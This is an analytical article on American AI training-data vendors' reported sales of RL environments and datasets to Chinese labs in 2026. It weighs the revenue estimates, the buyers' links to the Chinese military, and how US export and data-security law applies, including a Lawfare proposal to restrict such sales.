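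Forbes reported that AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, the largest figure for any one vendor. Startups often calculate recurring revenue by multiplying a recent month by twelve, so AfterQuery may not have collected that much in any actual year. Even so, China probably accounts for a substantial share of its revenue. Mercor was reportedly raising money at about ten times its annualized revenue. At the same ratio, AfterQuery's reported $3.2 billion valuation in September would imply revenue of about $320 million, with around 16% coming from Chinese labs. If investors valued AfterQuery at a higher multiple, as they usually do with younger and faster-growing companies, its revenue would be smaller and the Chinese share larger.

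At Mercor the share was much lower, about 2% of second-quarter revenue, though the company had hired an engagement manager for the region. Forbes also described communications suggesting purchase arrangements between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify what the employee was buying. ChinaTalk reported in November that data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold Alibaba RL environments for software engineering. This is the best-supported individual sale, unless both outlets relied on the same leak.

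Forbes had no revenue figure for Surge, but it reported that Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had travelled to China to meet lab executives. He was probably hoping to sell something, and the visits fit what SemiAnalysis believed about Moonshot and Zhipu, but they do not show that Surge signed any contracts. For Turing, Forbes had project documents that pointed to ByteDance as the customer. These are better evidence of actual work than a visit, but they do not show how much ByteDance spent.

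ChinaTalk later named all four companies and added Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes notes that the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied among the nine, and that the list does not mean they all sold RL environments.

### How the industry responded

Mercor declined to comment to Forbes, while AfterQuery and Surge said they do not disclose customers. None of the three denied selling to Chinese labs. King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026) reports that all four vendors did not answer questions from the New York Post at the end of August. Their silence is weak evidence that they sold to Chinese labs, because vendors keep their American customers secret too.

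Mercor does not seem to have retreated. Osawa, citing two unnamed people, reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese model developers as customers. By December the founders of two rivals, micro1 and Scale AI, were attacking Mercor over its Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that it was helping customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*), a much narrower response than denying the sales.

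Scale has the better claim to consistency. Roko's Basilisk reports that Scale withdrew from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 over national security concerns. That means ByteDance was trying to buy American data at least two years before the Forbes story, at a time when the trade had attracted almost no attention.

Sean Cai, a data consultant who defended the sales, told Forbes that restrictions would damage American open-source AI because only the two or three labs rich enough to build their own networks of experts could survive them. This argument depends on vendors needing Chinese revenue to keep serving smaller customers. A company like AfterQuery might have to shrink, leaving smaller American labs with fewer ready-made datasets to buy. But at its recent growth rate, Mercor could replace all its Chinese revenue within weeks, so the whole supply seems unlikely to collapse. Others in the industry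 told Forbes that the trade was shameful.

The same numbers count against the claim, from the other side of the debate, that only a rule will stop these vendors from selling to China. Roko's Basilisk writes that the sales are "holding up part of the business" because margins are thin and a dataset sold more than once is the most profitable thing a vendor has. That reasoning is sound, but it has little force for Mercor. According to 茄子, Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter, which at a $2 billion annual rate would leave about $660 million a year after direct costs. If Chinese labs paid $40 million a year and every dollar of it were profit, that would be only 6% of this amount. Mercor could afford to stop, as Scale did, but AfterQuery would find it much harder.

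### Checking the $500 million

Politicians and newspapers picked up the reported total of about $500 million a year, spent by the six largest Chinese labs with American data-labelling companies. Two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure, which they had heard from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives know their own budgets but would have had to guess what competitors spend. Because both entrepreneurs were repeating what buyers had told them, their accounts do not independently confirm each other. Buyers also have some reason to exaggerate to a supplier, because suppliers give better service to customers they expect to grow. Dagher has since changed the figure to "over $500 million", although King and EconoTimes both report it as approximate.

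The reported revenues offer a partial check on the total. Mercor's annualized revenue reached $2 billion in June, and 2% of that is $40 million. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million gives $90 million, or 18% of the total.

Even $90 million may be slightly generous, because Mercor was growing fast and June was probably its best month. The company took in $614 million in the first half of the year. If revenue was rising, the second quarter brought in more than half of that, or $307 million, and no more than three months at June's rate, or $500 million. Two per cent of those amounts is $6 million to $10 million for the quarter, which comes to about $25 million to $40 million over a year. With AfterQuery, the reported business is then $75 million to $90 million, between 15% and 18% of the total. (AfterQuery's figure is a minimum, so the true sum could be higher.)

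That leaves at least about $400 million unaccounted for. Surge is the obvious candidate because of its size. Its last known annual revenue was $1.2 billion, in 2024, and Turing's was about $300 million. To account for the $400 million by themselves, the two would need to earn more than a quarter of that combined revenue from Chinese labs, well over ten times Mercor's share. Surge has probably grown since 2024, so the required share may be lower. If Surge's revenue has doubled, the share would be about 15%, which is still high for a company whose largest customers are American.

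Smaller vendors could supply some of the rest. The Information reported that labs' contracts with data startups range from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and that a startup can reach $10 million in annualized revenue fairly quickly. Twenty such companies with $5 million each from China would add $100 million. That is possible, but most of the environment companies SemiAnalysis counted in January had only one to three customers, and few of them can have built much business in China on top of their work at home.

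The executives may also have been counting non-American vendors. Appen, whose work for Chinese developers Palazzolo described in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, is Australian and so does not belong in the total. But a Tencent executive asked roughly what the industry spends on foreign data might well have included it. A company like Sapien, with headquarters in San Francisco and labellers in China, is hard to classify.

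A November article on 虎嗅网 gave a lower estimate, putting China's core budget for high-end data at between somewhat over 1 billion and 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. The $500 million reported by Forbes is about 3.4 billion yuan, so spending with American vendors alone would exceed that entire budget. Both figures could be right if the Chinese one covers only purchases from domestic vendors, or if a large part of the $500 million is for ordinary labelling rather than high-end data. But the article uses its estimate to question the valuations of data companies, which gives its writer an incentive to choose a low number. The estimate is therefore a reason to be cautious about the Forbes figure, but it does not refute it.

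Another reason for caution is that Lambert found in the spring that the labs preferred to build in-house. An average of $83 million a year for each of six labs would be a lot of outside buying by comparison. At a typical price of one or two million dollars a quarter per contract, each lab would have roughly 10 to 20 contracts running at once. ByteDance or Alibaba could manage that, but a startup such as Moonshot probably could not, so the spending is likely to be very uneven if the total is correct.

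A total of $200 million to $300 million would fit this evidence about as well as $500 million does. At $250 million, AfterQuery and Mercor would account for about a third, and Surge and Turing could account for the rest with sales equal to 11% of their last known revenues. Figures reported for particular companies support a total of tens of millions of dollars a year, and the hundreds of millions beyond that come from the executives' estimate.

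### What the money could have bought

If the $500 million figure is right, it is perhaps 6 to 8% of all vendors' revenue. American labs spend much more. Hovde wrote in September 2025 that each leading AI lab was spending roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation, about twelve times the average for the six Chinese labs.

That comparison probably overstates how much more data American labs receive than Chinese labs. Exclusive data costs four to five times as much as data the vendor can resell, and Chinese labs appear to buy a good deal of resellable data. If a Chinese lab spent its whole $83 million on resellable data, the same data would cost $330 million to $415 million on exclusive terms. This is an extreme case, since some Chinese orders are presumably custom work and American labs also buy resellable data.

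The total also covers data labelling in general. EconoTimes points out that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments, and what the labs gained depends heavily on that share. If a tenth of the money went on environment tasks at $2,000 each, the labs would have received 25,000 tasks a year between them, about as many as DeepSeek extracted from GitHub to train a single model. If half did, they would have received 125,000. The rest could have gone on anything from expert demonstrations to ratings of chatbot answers. A lab can spend a great deal on ratings and make its assistant more pleasant without improving its ability to do work such as accounting.

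Small purchases can matter, however. In a guide from September, Mercor described training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an Alibaba model, on 1,928 tasks prepared by Mercor's specialists. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or about 54 more tasks. At $2,000 a task, the training set would cost $3.9 million, less than 1% of the reported Chinese spending. The guide does not mention any sale to Alibaba. The result comes from a company advertising its own product, and a gain on one set of office tasks is weak evidence of a model's general ability. But it does mean that a trade totaling $200 million would not be harmless if the money went on the right tasks.

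Forbes reported that ready-made data may also shorten the time Chinese labs spend testing training approaches. Roko's Basilisk goes further and says that a buyer skips months of trial and error. In its account, vendors develop their methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then use them to make standard packages for several customers. Along with the tasks, buyers get the results of long arguments inside American labs about what good work looks like, because the choice of problems and the grading rules reflect those arguments.

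How much a Chinese lab saves depends on how hard the tasks are. A dataset made for the strongest American model may be too hard for a weaker model to learn from through RL, leaving the lab with only the experts' worked answers, if the vendor supplies them. Older datasets could be more useful. Tasks that the best American models pass nearly every time are now worth little to the labs that first wanted them, but may be at the right level for a lab some months behind.

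## Late August 2026: the buyers' ties to the Chinese military

In a New York Post story of 30 August, Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that data vendors working for the Pentagon should not also serve Chinese military companies. That principle would rule out a sale only if the vendor works for the Pentagon and the Chinese lab buying the data counts as a military company.

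Even a sale to a lab with military ties helps the Chinese military only if the military uses that lab's models and the purchased data has made those models better at whatever the military uses them for.

### Vendors that work for the Pentagon

Scale AI has the best-known Pentagon business of any data vendor. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents to help military staff plan operations. But Scale is also the vendor that says it refuses to sell to Chinese labs, so it would lose no business under McCaul's rule, which might well handicap its competitors.

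The rule would affect the four vendors in the Forbes story only if they had Pentagon work to lose. Mercor cannot have had much in the first half of 2026, when companies that build foundation models supplied 91% of its $614 million in revenue. That left about $55 million from all other customers, including any government ones. If the Pentagon paid a good part of that $55 million, Mercor would have a reason to drop the Chinese labs, which accounted for about 2% of its second-quarter revenue.

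The rule would be much stronger if it also covered the companies that supply the Pentagon's suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A vendor that makes tasks for OpenAI is improving a product that OpenAI sells to the military. American labs are the vendors' main source of income, so few vendors would keep a Chinese contract if it meant losing the labs' business. But the Pentagon would then have to ask the labs who makes their training data, which the labs prefer to keep secret.

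### What the Pentagon's list does

"Chinese military company" is a legal term. Section 1260H of the defence authorization act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of such companies every year. A company belongs on the 1260H list if it does business directly or indirectly in the United States and meets either of two conditions:

- The Chinese military or certain related state bodies own or control it, or it acts on their behalf.
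- It is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.

Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of bringing civilian companies and universities into defence work. Under the law, a company can qualify as a contributor by holding a licence for military production, advertising on a military procurement site, having a research partnership with China's industry ministry or having an address in a military-civil fusion zone. A company can meet the test without ever having sold anything to the military. In September 2025 a federal judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI, although he rejected most of the Pentagon's reasons. He ruled that it was enough that DJI had received a form of state support and that its drones had substantial military uses.

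Tencent is the clearest case among the reported buyers of American data. The Pentagon added it to the list in January 2025, in an edition that named 134 companies. Tencent called this a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier. Alibaba's status is less clear because in February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new edition that included Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it the same day. Alibaba said there was no basis for calling it a military company and threatened legal action. Xiaomi, which now also develops AI models, successfully challenged its designation under an earlier version of the list in 2021. A judge blocked the designation, and the Pentagon dropped it.

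In a letter of 18 December 2025, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), Republican committee chairs asked the defence secretary to add more companies to the list. Part of their case against the drug contractor WuXi was that people from military medical institutions had sat on its management committee. Republic World (2025) reports that the chairs also discussed DeepSeek, citing military procurement documents from April to October 2025 that listed tools based on its models among the items sought. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's separate Entity List, which restricts exports.

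The 1260H list mainly restricts what the Pentagon buys. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027, it may not buy their goods and services through third parties either, although components are exempt. These rules do not cover the data trade, because the Chinese company is the buyer. An American vendor can sell to Tencent without breaking them, and the Pentagon can keep buying from that vendor.

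A related rule, also in force since 30 June 2026, is closer to what McCaul wanted. It bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company whose lobbying firm also represents a listed company. A lobbying firm therefore has to choose between defence contractors and listed Chinese clients. Congress could require data vendors to make the same choice, but the effect would depend on which labs were on the list at the time.

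### Do the labs have military customers?

The most systematic evidence on who supplies AI to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, comes from two studies by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The earlier one, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used language models to extract the winners and prices, and checked some of the results by hand. "AI-related" is a broad category that includes drones, virtual reality and smart manufacturing as well as language models.

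At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them by what their websites said about ownership. State-owned companies and defence research institutes took 11 of the top 15 places. But 243 of the 338, or 72%, were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of them almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

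Many private Chinese companies sell AI to the PLA. This makes it more plausible that any given lab does, but it is weak evidence about Alibaba or Moonshot in particular. The private suppliers in the study include iFlytek Digital, which works on speech processing and translation, and PIESAT, which makes software for satellite and radar data. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other private company. The labs said to buy American data may appear further down the ranking, but none was among the PLA's most frequent suppliers in these records.

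The contracts were also small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, about what Chinese labs reportedly spend on American training data in one year. The average for a private company was $170,048, less than a quarter of the average for a state-owned one. That amount is negligible for Alibaba but could matter to a young startup. McFaul and colleagues point out that winning a public contract can lead to others that the PLA does not advertise. Their data also excludes classified purchases, so the true total must be higher.

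The vast majority of the private companies and research institutions they studied were not under US sanctions, so a vendor that checked its customers only against American lists would miss most of the PLA's private suppliers.

The most specific public allegation about one of the labs concerns Zhipu and comes from a joint report by two House committees. Their chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released it on 20 November, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), Annex A of the report states that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence,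 cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They inferred from the visits, with "moderate confidence", that the bureau had a channel to Zhipu, but they did not describe what was discussed.

In American intelligence reports, moderate confidence usually means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement. The committees may have more evidence than they published, since the report's table of contents lists a classified annex.

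The visits do not prove that Zhipu sold anything. The visitors might have wanted to buy something, watch a demonstration, or ask about attacks on Zhipu's own systems. They did not need to visit just to use Zhipu's models, because anyone can download the weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. If the visits led to anything, it was probably something that the unit could not download, such as a customized version or early access to a new model. The bureau would have good reason to be interested, since the committees write that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considers Zhipu's newest open model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks.

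An older allegation concerns Zhipu's founders. *Bloomberg* (Seyfferth, 2026), an item on the German site Dr. Web about the news agency's reporting, says that four of them worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, the British security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. A tie between founders and a funder is weaker evidence than a contract. Still, Zhipu has more publicly reported links to the security services than the other suspected buyers, and American vendors have more reason to be wary of it than of Moonshot, for example.

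### Does the military use their models?

The later CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), looks at what the PLA wants to buy. It draws on more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals (invitations for companies to bid) from the same two years. A language model translated the requests and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and referred back to the Chinese originals.

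Many of the requests have little to do with the kind of model that data vendors help train. The PLA wanted software to recognize submarines from sonar, combine satellite and radar images, calculate satellite orbits and identify people in masks. Training a model on investment banking exercises does not help with these tasks. Other requests do involve language models. One was for a system that would use a language model to gather information about the targets of psychological operations. Others were for translating Ukrainian and English documents, or monitoring online data for early signs of an epidemic.

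Most of the projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. Probasco and colleagues stress that the requests do not reveal whether anyone delivered a working system or whether the PLA adopted it. Outsiders cannot easily check individual examples either, because the documents are no longer online and the study leaves out citations to them. (There were more than three requests for every award notice in the earlier study, but it would be wrong to conclude that two-thirds of the projects failed, since the PLA may not publish every award.)

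More recent notices name particular models. IANS describes five that the House committees cite:

| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, to adapt for local use | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models to develop software and AI agents on an internal network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax |
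| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems | DeepSeek |

The July request for a cyber range is the most alarming, because the model was supposed to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". But the request was for a training facility, and the committees cited no case of the military using DeepSeek in a real operation. The May notice was only a request for comments. Still, PLA buyers have been asking for these models by name for almost two years, for purposes as ordinary as keeping medical records, so someone in the PLA is probably using at least one of them.

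The companies named in these notices overlap little with those on the Pentagon's list or those in the reported data sales. Tencent, which has been on the list since January 2025, appears in none of the five notices, and neither does ByteDance. DeepSeek appears in four, but the specific dealings Forbes described involved Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. This is probably partly because only some companies release the weights of their best models. The May project required models that would run entirely on a network without internet access, so the buyer needed weights it could download. ByteDance mostly keeps its best models closed.

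Because anyone can download a model with open weights, military use of one is also weak evidence of a relationship between the military and the lab that made it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama, an open model from Meta. That did not make the PLA a customer of Meta. Similarly, if the military requests Qwen in a notice, that is evidence that it values Alibaba's model, but not that Alibaba sold it anything. A contractor could download Qwen, set it up on the military's servers and keep the whole fee. Alibaba would then not be listed as a winner in award notices like those that McFaul and colleagues collected, even if the PLA used Qwen every day.

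### Did American data improve what the military uses?

Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic AI systems for defence purposes (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). The researchers did this distillation themselves, without data vendors and without needing a commercial lab to buy anything for them.

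The finding supports part of the concern about data sales, since it shows that Chinese military researchers have a use for American training material. However, the papers and patents describe research, and many such projects never become working equipment. The finding also suggests that the researchers could still use model outputs if the sales stopped, but these would not fully replace what vendors sell because they do not include RL environments.

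Among the cases of purchased data, Alibaba's has the fewest missing steps between the sale and military use. ChinaTalk reported that Mercor sold Alibaba RL environments for software engineering, and in May 2026 the PLA named Qwen among the models it wanted for developing software. But nobody has shown that Alibaba trained a published version of Qwen on Mercor's environments, or how much they improved its coding. It is also unknown whether the PLA's project went ahead and, if it did, which version of Qwen it used. Alibaba could have got much of the same improvement by extracting tasks from GitHub, as DeepSeek did.

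The PLA asked for Zhipu's GLM in October 2024, about a year before the release of GLM-4.6, the model that SemiAnalysis believed had benefited from American environments. The PLA's initial interest is therefore not evidence that American data had made GLM attractive. Zhipu may have bought data earlier than anyone has reported, though, and the PLA may have switched to newer versions since. The two CSET studies are similarly limited because their records end in December 2024, before almost all the reported sales.

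The PLA would probably use Chinese models even if they were somewhat worse than American ones. It needs software that runs on isolated networks, and it is unlikely to want an American model in a command system. Better training data would therefore affect how good its tools are more than whether it has them. A modest improvement could be strategically important in tools that find weaknesses in an opponent's network, but not in tools that handle medical records.

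Supporters of restrictions can fairly reply that nobody should have to trace a dataset to a military computer. When a lab publishes a better model, the PLA can use it for free the same day. Chinese law also requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so the PLA may be able to get even a closed model. Probasco and colleagues make a similar argument about chips. They write that the PLA is using Chinese language models trained on American processors, and conclude that looser export controls would help it. They also have more direct evidence for chips, in requests for advanced American-designed semiconductors, while the argument about training data depends on the PLA's use of models trained on it.

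But this reasoning applies to anything that improves a Chinese model, including published American research and American open models such as Llama. It justifies restricting data sales only if the data improves the models noticeably and the labs could not easily get the same improvement elsewhere. Mercor's own experiments suggest that a few thousand good tasks can noticeably improve a model's office work, but they do not rule out that a Chinese lab could write the tasks itself.

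Linking cybersecurity data to military use would take much less inference, because the data teaches a skill close to the one the military wants. Tencent had asked for such data, though ChinaTalk did not establish that anyone supplied it. The 1260H rules would not stop a vendor from selling Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list, data that teaches a model to find software flaws.

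## September 2026: what US law allowed, and a proposal to restrict sales

The Pentagon's 1260H list does not stop American vendors from selling training data to Tencent, but another federal law might. Ibrahim Dagher, who is studying for a law degree and a doctorate at Yale, wrote in Lawfare on 8 September that "virtually no laws" governed data vendors' dealings with Chinese AI companies, and he proposed a new one. He was close to right about most of the reported buyers, but he overlooked Zhipu. American companies have needed a licence to send Zhipu unpublished software since January 2025.

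### Personal data and the Data Security Program

The US law most closely related to sales of AI training data to China is the Data Security Program, a Justice Department rule in force since 8 April 2025. The department's overview, *Data Security*, describes the program as "effectively export controls" on Americans' personal data.

Its authority comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate or block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents mostly use it for sanctions. President Trump declared the relevant emergency in May 2019, over foreign adversaries' access to American technology and data. In February 2024 President Biden added Executive Order 14117, which told the attorney general to write rules on bulk personal data. Dagher points out that the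 order's findings mention that personal data can "fuel the creation and refinement of artificial intelligence".

The resulting rule forbids Americans to knowingly sell or license bulk sensitive data about Americans to a "covered person". Every lab based in China is a covered person automatically, without any official having to name it. The term includes any foreign company that is organized in China, has its main place of business there or is at least half owned by such companies. According to DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, the text of the rule, the amount that counts as "bulk" over 12 months depends on the kind of data:

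- human genomes: more than 100 people
- biometric identifiers such as voice prints: more than 1,000 people
- precise locations: more than 1,000 devices
- health or financial records: more than 10,000 people
- linked identifiers, such as names with Social Security numbers: more than 100,000 people

Removing the names makes no difference, since anonymized data counts too.

Most of what data vendors sell is outside the rule regardless of quantity. Section 202.249(b)(1) excludes data that "does not relate to an individual", including trade secrets and proprietary information. The department explained in the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) that it was worried about espionage, surveillance and blackmail, and did not want to regulate business data unrelated to individuals. It gave the example of a company that tracks packages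 through its workers' devices. The packages' locations are outside the rule, but if the company links them to the worker carrying the device, they relate to an individual.

Some training data would still be illegal to sell to Chinese labs. A vendor could not sell them a medical dataset built from the real records of more than 10,000 Americans, although it could sell one with invented patients. The law is less clear about speech recordings for training voice models. Recordings of more than 1,000 Americans might count as biometric identifiers, but the definition covers characteristics "used to recognize or verify" a person's identity, and a vendor could argue that it was selling speech for another purpose. Recordings of people using apps would usually be illegal to sell only if they contained linked identifiers for more than 100,000 Americans, over three times the number of contractors Mercor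 pays.

When the department wrote the rule, it considered AI training as a way for personal data to leak. In one of its examples, the American subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on bulk health data, and users can get the chatbot to reproduce that data. According to the text on CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations, licensing the chatbot to covered persons is illegal because the company knew or should have known that they could extract the data. An accounting exercise with invented suppliers contains no such data.

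### What the export rules cover

The other relevant law is the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to nearly everything in the United States and to items of US origin anywhere in the world. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025), a note in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that even American items missing from the Commerce Control List, which covers sensitive goods such as advanced chips, are subject to rules about who may receive them and for what purpose. Companies tend to associate the regulations with that list. Items not on it are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to most Chinese buyers without a licence, so a vendor could easily think the regulations did not apply to it.

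An "item" can be a physical product, software or technology. Software roughly means computer programs, as it ordinarily does. The rules define technology more narrowly than usual, as information necessary for developing, producing, operating or repairing an item, or for a few similar activities. They do not cover information outside this definition at all.

An RL environment is at least partly software. The imitation accounting program described earlier is software, and so is the script that checks its database. The invoices, task instructions, rubrics and expert demonstrations are information, and it is less clear whether they count as technology. A lawyer's worked memo, for example, is probably outside the rules, because the definition is aimed at engineering know-how and the memo contains legal reasoning and nothing about how to build a model. But the definition does not settle the matter.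 One could argue that the memo is technology because a lab uses it to develop a model, and the model is an item. A vendor in doubt can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

An engineer's demonstration, such as a worked answer on chip design, could itself be technology on the control list if it revealed how to make a controlled chip, as Hovde had warned. The vendor might then need a licence to send it to any lab in China.

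The rules exempt software and technology that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction, and posting them on an open website is enough to qualify. Anyone may therefore send Zhipu the APEX-Agents suite, which Mercor has published in full. Mercor's private environments are not exempt, even if the same people built them in the same way.

A vendor might argue that its ready-made datasets are published because anyone can buy them. The rules do accept a subscription open to every willing buyer as a form of publication, but the argument would probably fail because buyers must also be free to pass the material on. A vendor that allowed this would soon lose its sales, since others could get the data from its existing customers.

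### Zhipu and the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organizations that US officials have reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. BIS added Zhipu and nine related companies on 16 January 2025, writing in the Federal Register (2025) that they advance China's military modernization through AI research. An exporter needs a licence to send them any item subject to the export rules, including EAR99 items, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The requirement applies whenever a listed company is a party to the transaction, so a seller who knew that Zhipu was the end user would still need a licence to sell through a reseller in Singapore.

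Zhipu objected that the decision had no factual basis and said, in a statement published by Geopolitechs (2025), that the listing would not materially affect its business. Its later models suggest that the listing did not cripple it, but they don't show whether it still bought American software.

An American vendor therefore needs a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished RL environment, at least for the software in it. If Surge was selling environments to Zhipu, as SemiAnalysis believed, and sent the software after 16 January 2025, it needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse. No public evidence shows that Surge did this. Dagher writes that virtually no laws apply, then immediately quotes SemiAnalysis's claim without mentioning that Zhipu, one of the two labs named in the claim, is on the Entity List.

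### Two sample sales

Suppose a vendor in San Francisco has built an accounting environment. It consists of a copy of an accounting program, a mailbox of invented invoices, 500 tasks with their verifiers, and 50 demonstrations by accountants. The environment costs $1 million, and Zhipu wants to buy it.

The Data Security Program does not prohibit the sale, because the invoices are not about real people. If the vendor had filled the mailbox with the files of a bankrupt lender, including the bank details of 12,000 Americans, it could not legally sell the package to Zhipu or any other Chinese company.

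The export rules do prevent this sale. The accounting program and the verifiers are unpublished American software. Nothing on the control list resembles them, so they are presumably EAR99, and the vendor wouldn't need a licence to sell them to most buyers. But Zhipu is on the Entity List, so the vendor has to apply for a licence and should expect a refusal.

The vendor might send only the invoices, instructions and demonstrations, without the software. This may be legal, depending on what counts as technology. But Zhipu would then have to rebuild the program and the verifiers, which are a large part of what it wanted to buy.

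The vendor could instead keep the environment on its own servers in California and let Zhipu's model connect over the internet. The model would send clicks and receive screenshots, and the software would never leave the country. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a similar gap for chips: BIS can restrict shipments of them but lacks clear authority over their use through the cloud. Lawmakers have proposed closing that gap. Until they do, hosting might be a legal way to supply a listed lab, although a cautious vendor would ask BIS first. Hosting is also less convenient for the lab, which would rather run thousands of attempts on copies next to its own chips.

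If the buyer is instead a Beijing lab that is not on the Entity List, the vendor can normally send the whole package without a licence, even if the lab is on the 1260H list.

The vendor still has to consider what the buyer will do with the package. Americans anywhere in the world may not support certain military-intelligence users or work on weapons of mass destruction, even if they export nothing. A vendor that knew the lab was preparing a model for a signals intelligence unit could break the law by writing tasks for the lab. But few vendors would know this, and a lab that intended such a use would be unlikely to tell them.

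For other products the answers are as follows:

| Product | Sale to Zhipu | Sale to a Chinese lab not on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished RL environment, sent as software | Licence required, refusal likely | Usually no licence |
| Expert demonstrations in law or finance, without software | Unclear, probably no licence | Usually no licence |
| Dataset that anyone may download and share | No licence | No licence |
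| Health records of more than 10,000 Americans, even anonymized | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Dagher's "virtually no laws" fairly describes the right-hand column, except for personal data. That column probably also covers most of the money, because the specific dealings Forbes described involved Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, which are not named in the notice that listed Zhipu.

### Dagher's proposal

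Dagher wants to extend the Data Security Program to training data. His plan has five parts:

1. The president would sign a new executive order under IEEPA, declaring that the supply of AI development services to countries such as China is a national emergency.
2. The Justice Department would write a rule on "covered AI development services". It would specify kinds of data, from reasoning written out by experts to RL environments.
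3. The department would name "covered AI developers" and bar direct sales to them.
4. Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to find out who owns the customer and what the customer will train. The vendor would be liable if it ignored obvious signs of a problem.
5. Informants who reported violations could collect rewards under an existing law.

Officials would update the lists of data and developers over time. Datasets available to the general public would stay outside the rule.

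A new emergency declaration seems necessary because the existing one concerns adversaries' access to Americans' information and to American communications technology, and a set of invented invoices is hard to fit into either category.

The ban would be narrower than the one on personal data, which applies to every company in China. A hospital in Shanghai could still buy a medical dataset if it passed the vendor's checks. But a new lab could also buy data until officials named it, so the ban would depend heavily on vendors' checks.

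The current rule already requires something similar. An American who sells bulk personal data to a buyer in, say, Singapore must have the buyer agree by contract not to resell it to a country of concern. For training data, such a promise would be too weak, because the buyer could keep the files and use them to train a model for a Chinese parent company. So Dagher would have vendors ask what the data will train. Vendors are often in a good position to find out. Mercor, for example, tests its verifiers by running the customer's own model.

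Dagher also argues that the government already regards this data as strategic. He writes that the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls high-quality training data "a national strategic asset". But that phrase introduces a section on building scientific datasets, so it only weakly supports restricting the sale of accounting exercises.

His other evidence is a July 2026 Financial Times report that China's commerce ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of AI training data abroad. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), officials were also considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced Chinese models. Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* adds that Reuters could not verify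 the report, and that the ministry and the three companies did not immediately respond to its questions.

If the report is correct, Chinese officials think their own labs' data is worth protecting. But that data may be quite different from what American vendors sell, so the report is not strong evidence that the American products are equally valuable. The proposals also concerned data leaving China, so Alibaba and ByteDance could still buy from American vendors, which would suit Beijing.

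### Free speech and the Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988 and widened in 1994, prevents presidents from using the law to block trade in "informational materials", such as books, films, photographs and news feeds. A vendor could argue that a collection of expert answers is also informational material, and so is exempt from a ban under IEEPA.

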